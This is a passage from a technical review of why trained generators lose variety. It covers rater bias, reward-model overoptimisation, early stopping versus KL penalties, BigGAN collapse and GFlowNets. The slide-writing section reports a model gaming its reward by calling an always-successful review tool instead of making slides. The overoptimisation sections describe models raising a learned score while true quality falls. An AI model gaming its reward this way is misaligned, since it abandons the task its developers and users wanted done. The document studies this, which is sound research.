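In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averaged the similarity between each model's answers to the same request. In 79% of cases the average was above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave identical mottos.

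These figures need a comparison, because any two answers to one request share a topic and often a format. Jiang and colleagues compared them with answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they describe that figure only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) sought a fairer baseline by using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original same-request pairs did so two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggests. Neither paper has a human baseline, and people's answers might also be similar. For example, many people asked for a metaphor about time might mention a river.

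*Artificial Hivemind* uses models' metaphors for time as its main example and describes them as forming two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time 50 times each and had a language model label the comparisons in every answer. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of answers and weavers in 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. Among the 617 answers that gave only one comparison, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. The answers are therefore concentrated, but "two clusters" describes them poorly. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it is a favourable example for the original claim.

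*Artificial Hivemind* and its critics had to decide when two texts count as alike. Asking a model to choose at random from a fixed list avoids that problem, because two choices are either the same or different. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. For some requests, the favoured option led by more than 14 in log-probability, or odds of over a million to one. Doubling the sampling temperature would halve that lead but still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

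The same models could describe the even distribution that they failed to sample from. Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method, uses this ability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which a user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one from the list. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changes to the prompt reliably increased measured variety. Models can therefore still produce some of the missing variety, but rarely do when asked for a single answer.

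The surveys of finished models can't show which stage of training made them repetitive. The experiments on random choice link the problem to training models to follow instructions, but that training can include worked examples as well as preference scores.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

One explanation for repetitive text is typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer text that seems familiar. A reward model trained on their choices learns the same preference, so maximising its score favours the answers that the starting model already gave most often.

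The penalised target from the previous section makes it possible to work out the effect. Let the learned score be the true quality of an answer, q(x), plus a bonus for familiarity, α log π_ref(x), where π_ref(x) is the answer's probability under the starting model. Putting this into the formula for the target gives

$$p_\beta(x)\propto \pi_{ref}(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{q(x)/\beta}$$

For answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same, so only the power can change their ratio. Without the bonus, the power is 1 and the answers keep their starting ratio. Any positive α shifts the ratio further toward the answer that was already more common.

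Suppose α = 0.1 and the starting model produces two equally good jokes, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would prefer the more familiar joke only 51% of the time, which few studies could distinguish from an even split. At β = 0.1, the target produces the more familiar joke 69% of the time. At β = 0.01, where the power is 11, it produces that joke 99% of the time.

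More raters would not remove this bias toward familiar wording and common answers, because it doesn't average out like random error. It is also hard to separate from sound judgement, since familiar wording may be clearer and an answer may be common because it is good. The preference is a bias only to the extent that it exceeds any real difference in quality.

Typicality bias can narrow the output even when the reward model reproduces people's choices perfectly. This differs from the gloss that Chen and colleagues found in image scores, where the learned score was wrong about people's taste, rating oily pictures highly when people disliked them.

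### One average for people with different tastes

Averaging can hide variety that people value even when every rating is honest. Consider two equally large groups of listeners, A and B, who rate three voices:

| Voice | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Husky | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

A generator that maximises the average rating makes only the plain voice, which is nobody's favourite. If it offered both the warm and the husky voice and let people choose, everyone could have a voice they rated 1.0. The average rating of a single output doesn't measure the value of that choice, however many listeners take part. The harm comes from combining averaging with maximising. Sampling in proportion to the same averages would do little harm, because the three voices would get 33%, 33% and 35% of the output.

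*Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Listeners* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related choice of score. Its model labels a voice's emotion, intensity, warmth and confidence. About ten people labelled each recording, and on average one person agreed with the majority of the others only 61% of the time.

One version of the score rewarded the model with the fraction of listeners who had chosen its label. If six out of ten listeners call a voice warm and four call it moderate, always answering "warm" scores 0.6, while matching the 60–40 split averages 0.52. Another version rewarded the model for matching the spread of votes. The fraction score gave better agreement with the majority label (77.8% against 69.6%), but the spread score did better on a measure that counts rare labels as heavily as common ones (50.1 against 47.6). The spread score's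 gain is modest, and this model describes voices rather than generating them, but the same arithmetic favours the majority answer in generators.

Learned scores are also less reliable when people disagree, which is when a single score is least able to represent everyone's taste. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 judgements for each test item and found that reward models matched human ratings less closely on answers that divided the raters, even when the overall quality was similar.

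An assistant meant to adapt to its user can collapse into behaving the same way with everyone. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a questioner trained with GRPO to find out how users like to have things explained. Eight users with different preferences, including an artist, an engineer and a doctor, received the same three questions in the same order. An identical first question is reasonable because the assistant has no information about the user yet, but the later questions should have depended on the answers. Training may have favoured a fixed sequence that works tolerably for the average user, though the example can't rule out other causes.

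### Narrowing under an accurate score

Training on an accurate score can still reduce variety. The clearest evidence comes from problems that a program can check, where no rater's taste is involved and every correct answer gets full marks. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on five kinds of problem with many solutions, using three reinforcement-learning methods. Variety among the correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of problem and method. In programming, the starting model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training, that number fell to as low as 22.

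All the correct answers received the same score, so the loss of variety is consistent with the advantage that common answers have in softmax training. Sampling drift could also contribute.

Seven leading commercial and open models were very accurate but very repetitive on these problems. Each averaged fewer than 1.5 effective modes, although some problems had as many as 355 solutions. On the three easier levels, these models were right 99.1% of the time, and two correct answers to the same problem differed only 23% of the time. A much smaller model was right on 27% of problems, but its correct answers differed 57% of the time. More sampling hardly helped, as even 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol included only one to four of the several hundred solutions to the programming problems. Combining answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model alone, because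 their usual solutions differed.

### Whether only bad outputs disappeared

Losing some kinds of output does no harm, as with the tinny voice that listeners disliked. A measure of variety that counts all outputs doesn't distinguish this from the loss of good ones.

The image results are open to that objection. If half of the starting model's images were unacceptable, and were as varied as the acceptable ones, removing them would halve the Vendi Score without reducing the variety among the rest. Liu, Li and colleagues measured a fall of about that size. They also report that recall for Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 1 to 0.07 with PickScore. That fall looks far too large to come from removing bad images, but it could also reflect a change in style. The starting model's recall of 1 suggests that recall was measured against that model's own images. If so, it would fall even if training only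 made every image glossier and kept all the differences between them.

Two other results make it less likely that the loss of variety in images is harmless. When Liu, Li and colleagues also rewarded variety, Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored higher than with plain GRPO on both PickScore (0.91 against 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1) and Vendi Score (44.0 against 36.2). At least some of the variety that plain GRPO removed was therefore compatible with high scores. Chen and colleagues' prompts asked for particular styles, so a generator that gave everyone the same glossy look left out styles that users had requested. A more direct test would have people rate images from before and after training, then compare the effective number of modes among only the acceptable ones.

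For text, that comparison has been made where a program can judge the answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues counted only correct solutions, so the disappearance of wrong ones can't explain their result. The size of the loss varies between experiments, and reinforcement learning doesn't always remove much good variety. The maths models of Yu and colleagues, for example, kept most of their effective modes. The objection that only bad answers disappear is even weaker for requests for a random choice, because every option on the list is acceptable.

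In the speech experiments, listeners who compared the two directly preferred the expressive speech that training on the transcription score had removed. That speech was therefore not bad output, even though the flatter recordings contained fewer errors.

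## Stopping training early: what it gains and what it costs

Developers usually save copies of a generator, called checkpoints, during training, and can release an earlier one instead of the last. Ueda and colleagues argue that HumanGAN depends on stopping early, because its objective leads to mode collapse if training runs to convergence. Early stopping is common partly because it doesn't require changing the objective.

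Developers stop early for three reasons, and each needs a different kind of check:

| Reason to stop | What happens if training continues | What reveals the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Falling variety | Some good outputs become rare, though average quality may still rise | A measure of variety across many outputs |
| Overoptimisation | The learned score rises while true quality falls | Fresh ratings from people or from a better judge |
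| Training collapse | Output quality suddenly breaks down | Almost any test of the outputs |

A checkpoint can avoid one of these problems and still have another. For example, a model saved just before training collapses may already have lost much of the variety in its outputs.

### Stopping at time t and a penalty of 1/t

For natural-gradient training on a fixed score D, stopping early gives the same generator as adding a KL penalty. Training for time t reweights the starting model's outputs by e^{tD(x)}, and the optimum under a penalty of weight β reweights them by e^{D(x)/β}, so the two agree when β = 1/t. For example, stopping at t = 10 gives the generator that a penalty weight of 0.1 would give after unlimited training.

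Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, work out what happens when developers use a penalty and also stop early. The penalty adds a term to the equation for the log-ratio of two outputs:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=D_i-D_j-\beta\left(\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}-\log\frac{\pi_{ref}(i)}{\pi_{ref}(j)}\right)$$

The new term pulls the ratio back towards its starting value, and the pull grows as the ratio moves away. The solution is

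$$p_t(x)\propto\pi_{ref}(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}\,D(x)\right)$$

The fraction in the exponent takes the place of t in the formula without a penalty. It gives the time at which an unpenalised run would reach the same generator:

| Training time | No penalty | β = 0.02 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 31.6 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 43.2 | 10.0 |
| 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 10.0 |

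A penalised run therefore follows the same path more slowly and never gets past the point that an unpenalised run reaches at time 1/β. Early stopping and the penalty preserve the same variety at a given average score. They differ mainly in convenience. With a penalty, developers don't have to stop at the right moment, but they have to choose β in advance. A single unpenalised run gives them a series of checkpoints, each equivalent to a different β.

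### Why the equivalence is only approximate for neural networks

Ordinary gradient ascent follows a different path. In the softmax example with three voices, training had greatly reduced the tinny voice's share by t = 10 but left the ratio of warm to husky almost unchanged, a combination that no single value of β produces.

A neural network also shares its parameters across prompts, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately. If every answer to a question is wrong, they all have the same score, and the formula doesn't change their proportions. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested this in practice and found that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers across all questions, and that variety was even lower on questions the model had not yet solved. The paper suggests that a loss of variety on solved questions spreads to the others.

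A penalty can sometimes help in a way that stopping early can't. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a KL penalty, and a penalty of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse. By the formula, that penalty is equivalent to stopping at t = 10,000, when even a score gap of 0.01 would have multiplied the odds by e^100. Such a weak penalty could hardly have preserved variety, so it more likely helped by steadying the updates.

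Some methods also periodically replace the reference model with the current model, which removes the penalty's fixed end point. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) analyses a method in which each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to e^{2r/β}, where r is the output's score. After k rounds with the same score, the exponent is 2kr/β, so the number of rounds acts as the training time.

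Two procedures with the same optimum can produce different models. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resetting the reference model with keeping the original one and lowering the penalty to β/i in round i. Both would reach the same distribution if every round converged. In practice, resetting the reference worked best, followed by lowering the penalty and then by keeping it fixed.

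### How true quality rises and then falls

When the score is a trained model, stopping early can also prevent overoptimisation. Measuring this with people would take a great many ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model to raise the score given by one of the smaller models. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

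For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gain in gold score with the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{KL(p_G\|\pi_{ref})}$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The peak is where log d = a/b − 1. Measured relative to the peak, the curve has the same shape whatever the constants:

| KL distance, relative to the peak | Gain in gold score, relative to the peak |
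|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| One half | 95% |
| At the peak | 100% |
| Twice | 92% |
| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, so stopping at half the best distance costs only about 5% of the gain. Going four times too far costs 39%. When developers are unsure, it is therefore cheaper to stop somewhat too soon. (The formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.)

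Gao and colleagues then varied the strength of a KL penalty. At any given KL distance, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, so they compare its effect to early stopping. The gold score result agrees with Tan and Hong's formula. However, the penalty also raised the learned score at a given distance, which conflicts with the formula because it allows only one learned score at each distance. Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Their training algorithm also already discouraged large moves away from recent versions of the model, which could have affected the comparison.

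Later work also finds that a KL penalty is an imprecise way to limit overoptimisation. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the gold score under a KL penalty rose consistently only while the model stayed close to the starting model. A method that estimated where the reward model was reliable avoided overoptimisation at greater distances. This suggests that distance from the starting model is a poor guide to when a score becomes misleading. *ARMOR* (2026) studied training that continues past the point where overoptimisation begins, using the best checkpoint so far as the reference. It explains that a model can still collapse onto a few "shortcut" modes with little penalty if the reference already contains them. A very strong penalty (β = 1) restrained good and bad changes alike.

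DPO needs no reward model, but its quality curves have a similar shape. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO and two related methods to train models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged the summaries against ones written by people. Most runs with a weak penalty did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Listeners also rated the Korean speech model lower after its third round of preference pairs than after its second.

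More comparisons make a learned score more reliable, but the safe distance grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on the gain in true score that is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL distance. They therefore recommend increasing K in proportion to log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, and so raises the limit on the gain by only about 40%. Their experiments, which covered that range with reward models of three sizes, fitted the square root of log M well. But they selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a generator. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL distance than selecting the best of several answers to achieve the same improvement, so a distance limit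 from one method may be wrong for the other.

A KL limit chosen to prevent overoptimisation may do little to preserve variety. If a model has five equally likely ideas for a joke and collapses onto one, its KL distance from the original model is only log 5, or about 1.6. A limit of 12 would let it collapse onto an answer that it originally gave about once in 160,000 attempts.

### A provable stopping rule

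If developers know how wrong a score could be, they can calculate when to stop training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove a stopping rule of this kind for small decision problems, such as finding a route through a grid. They describe a model's behaviour by a vector η, which lists how often it takes each action in each situation. For a generator with a single prompt, η is just the list of output probabilities. Each score rises fastest when η moves in a particular direction.

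Suppose the directions for the true and learned scores differ by at most an angle θ. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{i+1}-J_i}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|}<\sin\theta\;\|R\|$$

J is the average learned score at each step, and ‖R‖ is the fastest rate at which it could rise. The left side is the gain in learned score per unit of movement. If θ is 30°, the rule stops training when the next step would be more than 60° from the learned score's direction. The true score's direction could then be more than 90° from the step, so the step could lower the true score.

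Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of environments, scores and settings. Optimising the learned score eventually lowered the true score in 19.3% of them without the stopping rule, and in none with it. But the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule has to be safe for every true score within the angle θ, so it often stops training while the actual true score is still rising. If developers set θ too low, the rule no longer guarantees that the true score won't fall.

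The rule accounts for errors in the score but not for the variety of outputs. If the score is perfectly accurate, θ is 0 and so is the right-hand side. Training then continues until the score can rise no further and the generator makes only top-scoring outputs.

### BigGAN and training collapse

BigGAN is the best-known case of stopping before training collapse. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained this large GAN on ImageNet photographs. Their main version collapsed after about 165,000 training iterations, give or take 13,000 over eight runs. The smaller GAN it was based on had run for a million iterations without collapsing. Brock and colleagues took their results from checkpoints saved before the collapse.

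"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis" describes attempts to prevent collapse, starting with the generator. In some of the generator's layers, the largest singular value, which measures how much a layer can stretch its input, grew throughout training and shot up at the collapse. Limiting these values did not prevent collapse, but applying the R₁ gradient penalty to the discriminator did. At the recommended penalty strength of 10, training became stable, but the Inception Score fell by 45%. At a strength of 1, the weakest that prevented collapse, the score still fell by 20%.

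Brock and colleagues therefore chose to let training collapse late, because by then the generator was already good. This is reasonable when checkpoints are easy to save, since the collapse wastes only the computation after the best one. These figures show a loss of image quality but not how the penalty affected variety, because the Inception Score can miss a loss of variety within a class. A GAN can also be stable without losing image quality in this way. BigGAN ran for many hundreds of thousands of iterations without collapsing on a dataset of 292 million images, and R3GAN later combined gradient penalties with a different loss to get both stable training and good images.

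### Truncation as a dial after training

Brock and colleagues also found a way to adjust variety without retraining. BigGAN's noise input z is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. To truncate it, they redrew any number whose size was above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold gives better individual images but less variety, because all the inputs are closer to zero. The table shows the results for images 128 pixels wide. (A lower FID is better.)

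| Amount of truncation | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 98.8 |
| Chosen for the best FID | 7.7 | 126.5 |
| Chosen to match real photographs' Inception Score | 9.6 | 166.3 |
| Chosen for the highest Inception Score | 25 | 206 |

A little truncation improves both measures. With more truncation, the Inception Score keeps rising while FID gets worse, because FID penalises the lost variety.

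Some of Brock and colleagues' larger models produced visibly flawed images when given truncated noise. Under ordinary training, only 16% of their models worked well with truncated noise. Adding a small penalty for similarity between filters in the same layer raised this to 60%.

Truncation is reversible, whereas a generator that has lost a mode in training can't recover it by widening its noise. So when users want different amounts of variety, keeping a varied checkpoint and narrowing its output on request is safer. Best-of-n sampling gives similar control over language models. The model writes n answers, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Gao and colleagues give the resulting KL distance as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for two answers and 1.84 for 16. The drawback is that every request needs n answers instead of one.

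### A slide-writing model that stopped making slides

Overoptimisation and mode collapse can occur together. In *Learning to Present*, Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) used GRPO with no KL penalty to train a 7-billion-parameter language model to make business presentations with 14 software tools.

| Model | Quality, from 0 to 1 | Presentations completed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.544 | 70.8% |
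| Step 200 | 0.724 | 95.8% |
| Step 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Step 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

By step 1,000, the model was using all 35 of its turns to call a tool that reviews the presentation, and it never made a slide. The review tool always returned success, which earned 0.01 points per call, while more useful tools could fail and lose points. Kumar and Arunachalam kept the checkpoint from step 200. They don't report quality for any checkpoint between steps 200 and 300, so a slightly later one might have been better.

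The training reward gave no warning of the collapse because it rose throughout, averaging −0.59 in steps 200 to 249, −0.24 in steps 300 to 349 and about −0.1 from step 400. Kumar and Arunachalam at first took the wide spread of rewards at step 300 as a sign of healthy variety, but tests of the model showed they were wrong. One of their ideas for future work is to stop training when the reward levels off. In this run, that would have been too late, because the model had stopped making presentations well before then.

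### No stopping time gives the human-acceptable distribution

One might hope that training passes through the human-acceptable distribution, D(x)/Z, on its way to collapse. In general, it doesn't.

Suppose natural-gradient training did reach the human-acceptable distribution at some time t. For every pair of outputs i and j, the starting ratio p_0(i)/p_0(j) multiplied by e^{t(D_i − D_j)} would have to equal D_i/D_j. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

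$$t=\frac{\log(D_i/D_j)-\log\big(p_0(i)/p_0(j)\big)}{D_i-D_j}$$

whenever the two scores differ. Every such pair has to give the same t. Now let a generator start with three equally likely sounds, rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The first two give t = log(1.5)/0.3, or about 1.35, and the last two give t = log(2)/0.3, or about 2.31. No stopping time satisfies both, which proves that early stopping cannot reach the human-acceptable distribution in general.

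The same thing happens with any three different positive scores and equal starting probabilities. The formula for t is then the slope of the logarithm between two scores, which gets smaller as the scores rise. Outputs with equal scores can also rule out a solution, because they must end up with equal probabilities but keep their starting ratio at every checkpoint.

There are exceptions. A starting distribution could happen to have exactly the right shape. If the generator starts with equal probabilities for all outputs, a solution always exists when there are only two different scores, and training on log D instead of D would reach the human-acceptable distribution at t = 1. But real generators rarely start that way.

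### Dependence on the starting model

An early checkpoint keeps the starting model's preferences, whether or not people share them. Under ordinary gradient training without a KL penalty, these preferences can get stronger, as *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes. Stopping early limits how much they strengthen but doesn't correct the initial imbalance.

Stopping early can also keep good outputs rare if they were rare at the start. Suppose an output starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and scores 0.1 more than all the others. By t = 10, its probability is only about 2.7 in 10,000, and it doesn't reach one half until t = 92. If a developer stops at t = 10 to protect common outputs, the generator still rarely produces this better one.

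Stopping a GAN's training early can reduce variety, because the generator may still be learning to cover its data. Hyun and colleagues' GAN, for instance, gained recall late in training. Brock and colleagues found that partly trained models sometimes mixed features of different classes in one image. They also found that BigGAN had more difficulty with crowds than with dogs, so a checkpoint that is good enough for dogs may be too early for crowds.

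### Prompts that mature at different times

Stopping early can help substantially when training would otherwise go on too long. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 20 passes through the data and tested it on two harder sets of problems. Between passes 5 and 20, success on a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping after pass 5 would have avoided the 4.6-percentage-point fall and missed a gain of 0.4 points.

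A single stopping time applies to every prompt, but prompts need different amounts of training. Suppose two prompts each begin with two equally likely answers, whose scores differ by 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.05 for the second. At t = 10, the better answer is 148 times as likely as the other for the first prompt, but only 1.6 times as likely for the second. Stopping at that point loses almost all the variety on the first prompt while improving the second only a little.

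Maths models also master some problems well before others. In Chen and colleagues' run, problems that the model solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3% of the training weight. In *Composition-RL* (2026), the model eventually solved about 75% of its 12,000 prompts every time, which left about 3,000 useful ones. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), the model had newly mastered 443 prompts by step 80, and its accuracy on a competition test rose from 22.1% to 32.7% over the same steps.

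Developers could instead decide separately for each prompt when to stop training on it. Chen and colleagues tried training only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong. On difficult tests, this raised success within 256 attempts above the starting model's level, while training on problems with higher success rates caused progressively larger declines. One correct answer in eight can be luck, so it doesn't show, as they conclude, that further training on a problem can't help at 256 attempts. A model that solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, but still only a 40% chance within 256. Because the same parameters are used for every problem, training on the remaining problems may also reduce the variety of answers to those set aside.

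### Choosing the checkpoint

Several numbers that developers already record are poor guides to the best checkpoint. The training reward was a poor guide in the slide experiment. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at recognising preferred answers was strongly related to the quality of its summaries.

Even a stopping rule based on output quality can act too late. *Beyond Variance* (2026) allowed some experiments to end early to prevent irreversible collapse. Training stopped after test performance had fallen at five consecutive checkpoints, and the best checkpoint was kept. This rule can catch a breakdown in performance, but it would miss a model that stays accurate while its outputs become repetitive.

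*Critical-State RL* (2026) uses a simple calculation to show why it is useful to measure true quality. The learned score is 1 − e^{−s}, where s increases during training, and the true score is 1 − e^{−s} − 0.15s.

| When training stops | Average step | True score |
|---|---|---|
| True score stops improving | 9.2 | 0.560 |
| Learned score stops improving | 19.0 | 0.547 |
| Fixed length | 60 | 0.449 |

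The best possible true score is 0.565. Using the learned score doubles the length of training but lowers the true score only slightly, because both curves are fairly flat by then. This example is designed so that the harm grows gradually, whereas the slide-writing model went from its best checkpoint to complete failure within 100 steps.

To stop training early enough to preserve variety, developers need to measure it at each checkpoint. d'Aliberti and colleagues did this over eight passes through their training data. On a meal-planning task, the variety of correct answers fell almost to zero in their smaller models under ordinary training. They could measure this variety only on prompts where the model gave at least two correct answers, so the set of prompts changed between checkpoints. A model that is right 5% of the time has only a 6% chance of giving two or more correct answers in eight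 attempts, compared with 96% for a model that is right half the time. An apparent change in variety could therefore come from the change in prompts. Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts, with more attempts where correct answers are rare, would avoid this.

If no program can judge the outputs, someone has to rate new samples from each checkpoint. Picking the checkpoint with the highest rating introduces a further bias, because that rating may be high partly by chance. Among ten equally good checkpoints with independent rating errors, the highest-rated one will on average look about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. A second set of ratings for the chosen checkpoint removes this bias.

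A developer who wants both quality and variety could set a minimum average rating and, among the checkpoints that meet it, choose the one with the largest effective number of modes among acceptable outputs. This will often be an earlier checkpoint than the one with the highest rating.

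## Aiming at a spread of acceptable outputs

Developers can choose a distribution that contains the variety they want and train the generator towards it. Stopping training early can't in general bring a generator to the human-acceptable distribution, because that distribution isn't the target of the score-maximising objective.

### Three targets that keep variety

A target can give each output a probability proportional to its score D, as the human-acceptable distribution does, or to a power of that score, D^k. It can also give equal probability to every output above a threshold and none to the rest. The table shows the resulting shares for the three voices, which listeners rated 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. The last column covers a different case, where good outputs score 1, poor ones score 0.01, and there are a million poor outputs for every good one.

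| Target | Warm | Husky | Tinny | Share of good outputs in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to D | 39% | 37% | 24% | 0.01% |
| Proportional to D⁴ | 51% | 41% | 8% | 99% |
| Equal above a threshold of 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

In the second case, sampling in proportion to D gives a good output only about once in 10,000 samples. Each poor output is rare, but for every good output there are a million poor ones, and together they have about 10,000 times its weight. The vowel experiments varied only two numbers, so there was limited room for bad sounds. In the original 513 dimensions, there would be vastly more ways for a sound to be wrong than right.

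Raising the score to a power suppresses poor outputs, but it also magnifies differences between good ones. If the poor outputs scored 0.8 instead of 0.01, making 99% of samples good would take a power of about 83. At that power, a voice rated 0.95 would be 89 times as common as one rated 0.90.

Both of these targets also need a score with a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to scores of 0.9 and 0.6 changes their shares from 60% and 40% to 54% and 46%, yet a reward model trained on comparisons fits its training data equally well with any constant added to its scores. A threshold avoids this problem because the same constant can be added to it. But someone has to choose the threshold, and setting it at 0.92 would leave only the warm voice.

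### Sampling from people's choices

*Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* samples from a distribution by having people choose repeatedly between the current option and a random alternative. In the earlier example, this kept two sounds rated 0.9 and 0.6 at shares of 60% and 40%. Those shares are stable because the chain moves from the better sound to the worse one (60% × 40%) as often as it moves back (40% × 60%). For this to work, the procedure must be as likely to propose the worse sound when the better one is current as the reverse.

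Sanborn and Griffiths tested this on distributions they had taught to people. Fifty participants learned to tell farmed fish, whose heights followed a bell curve, from ocean fish, which could be any height. They then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm. The average heights in the samples were close to those taught, and participants who had learned a wider distribution produced more spread-out samples. The spread tended to be too large, perhaps because people misjudged heights or chose less decisively than the theory assumes.

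This experiment tested sampling in the right proportions more directly than either vowel experiment, because the correct answer was known. However, Sanborn and Griffiths excluded ten participants, eight of them because their chains had not met and so had probably not converged. These exclusions make the method look somewhat more reliable.

The method needs no reward model or list of modes, but it needs many choices and still works poorly when bad outputs far outnumber good ones. If there were a million poor sounds for every good one, and alternatives were drawn from all sounds, a chain would leave a good sound after about 100 choices and then need about a million to find another.

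A model can also make the choices in place of a person. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) used GPT-4, and *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) used a model that compares images. This makes choices much cheaper to collect, but the samples then reflect the model's preferences rather than people's.

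### GFlowNets

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to sample in proportion to a score without running a long Markov chain for every sample. Bengio, Jain and colleagues designed it for objects built step by step, such as molecules (*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*, 2021).

The method is like water running through pipes. Water enters at the empty starting point, splits at each choice of what to add, and leaves at each finished object at a rate equal to that object's score. If inflow equals outflow at every partly built object, a generator that picks each step in proportion to its flow makes each finished object with probability D/Z, where D is the object's score and Z is the sum of all the scores.

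The flows matter because several routes can lead to the same object. Suppose a molecule has two blocks, each A or B, and the order in which they are added makes no difference. The possible molecules, AA, AB and BB, each score 1. A method that makes every route equally likely produces AB half the time, because two routes lead to it. In a GFlowNet, 1.5 units flow through each first block. From A, 1 unit goes to AA and 0.5 to AB. From B, 1 unit goes to BB and 0.5 to AB. Each molecule therefore receives 1 unit and appears a third of the time. The number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the molecule, so a method that ignored it would strongly favour large molecules over high-scoring ones.

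A neural network learns the flows. Its loss at each partly built object is the squared difference between the log inflow and the log outflow. The training examples don't have to come from the current generator, so Bengio and colleagues made 5% of the choices at random to keep exploring.

One test of the GFlowNet used molecules built from blocks, scored by a model's prediction of how strongly each would bind to a particular protein. Among the 1,000 best molecules from each method, the average similarity between pairs was 0.44 for the GFlowNet, 0.59 for a Markov chain method and 0.62 for PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The GFlowNet also found more than 1,500 distinct molecular cores with scores above 8, compared with fewer than 100 for the Markov chain method. Variety is especially useful here because the predictions may be wrong, and a varied batch is more likely to include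 a molecule that works in the laboratory.

The guarantee that a GFlowNet matches its target depends on conditions that large problems rarely meet. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) notes that the training examples have to cover every valid route. Bengio and colleagues could not come close to this, because they had at most a million training examples for up to 10¹⁶ partial and finished molecules. In practice, GFlowNets often produce too many poor outputs. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) found that the average score of the outputs started well below the target's average and sometimes never reached it, even after tens of thousands of training rounds. *Pessimistic Backward Policy for GFlowNets* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that training on too few routes leaves high-scoring outputs too rare.

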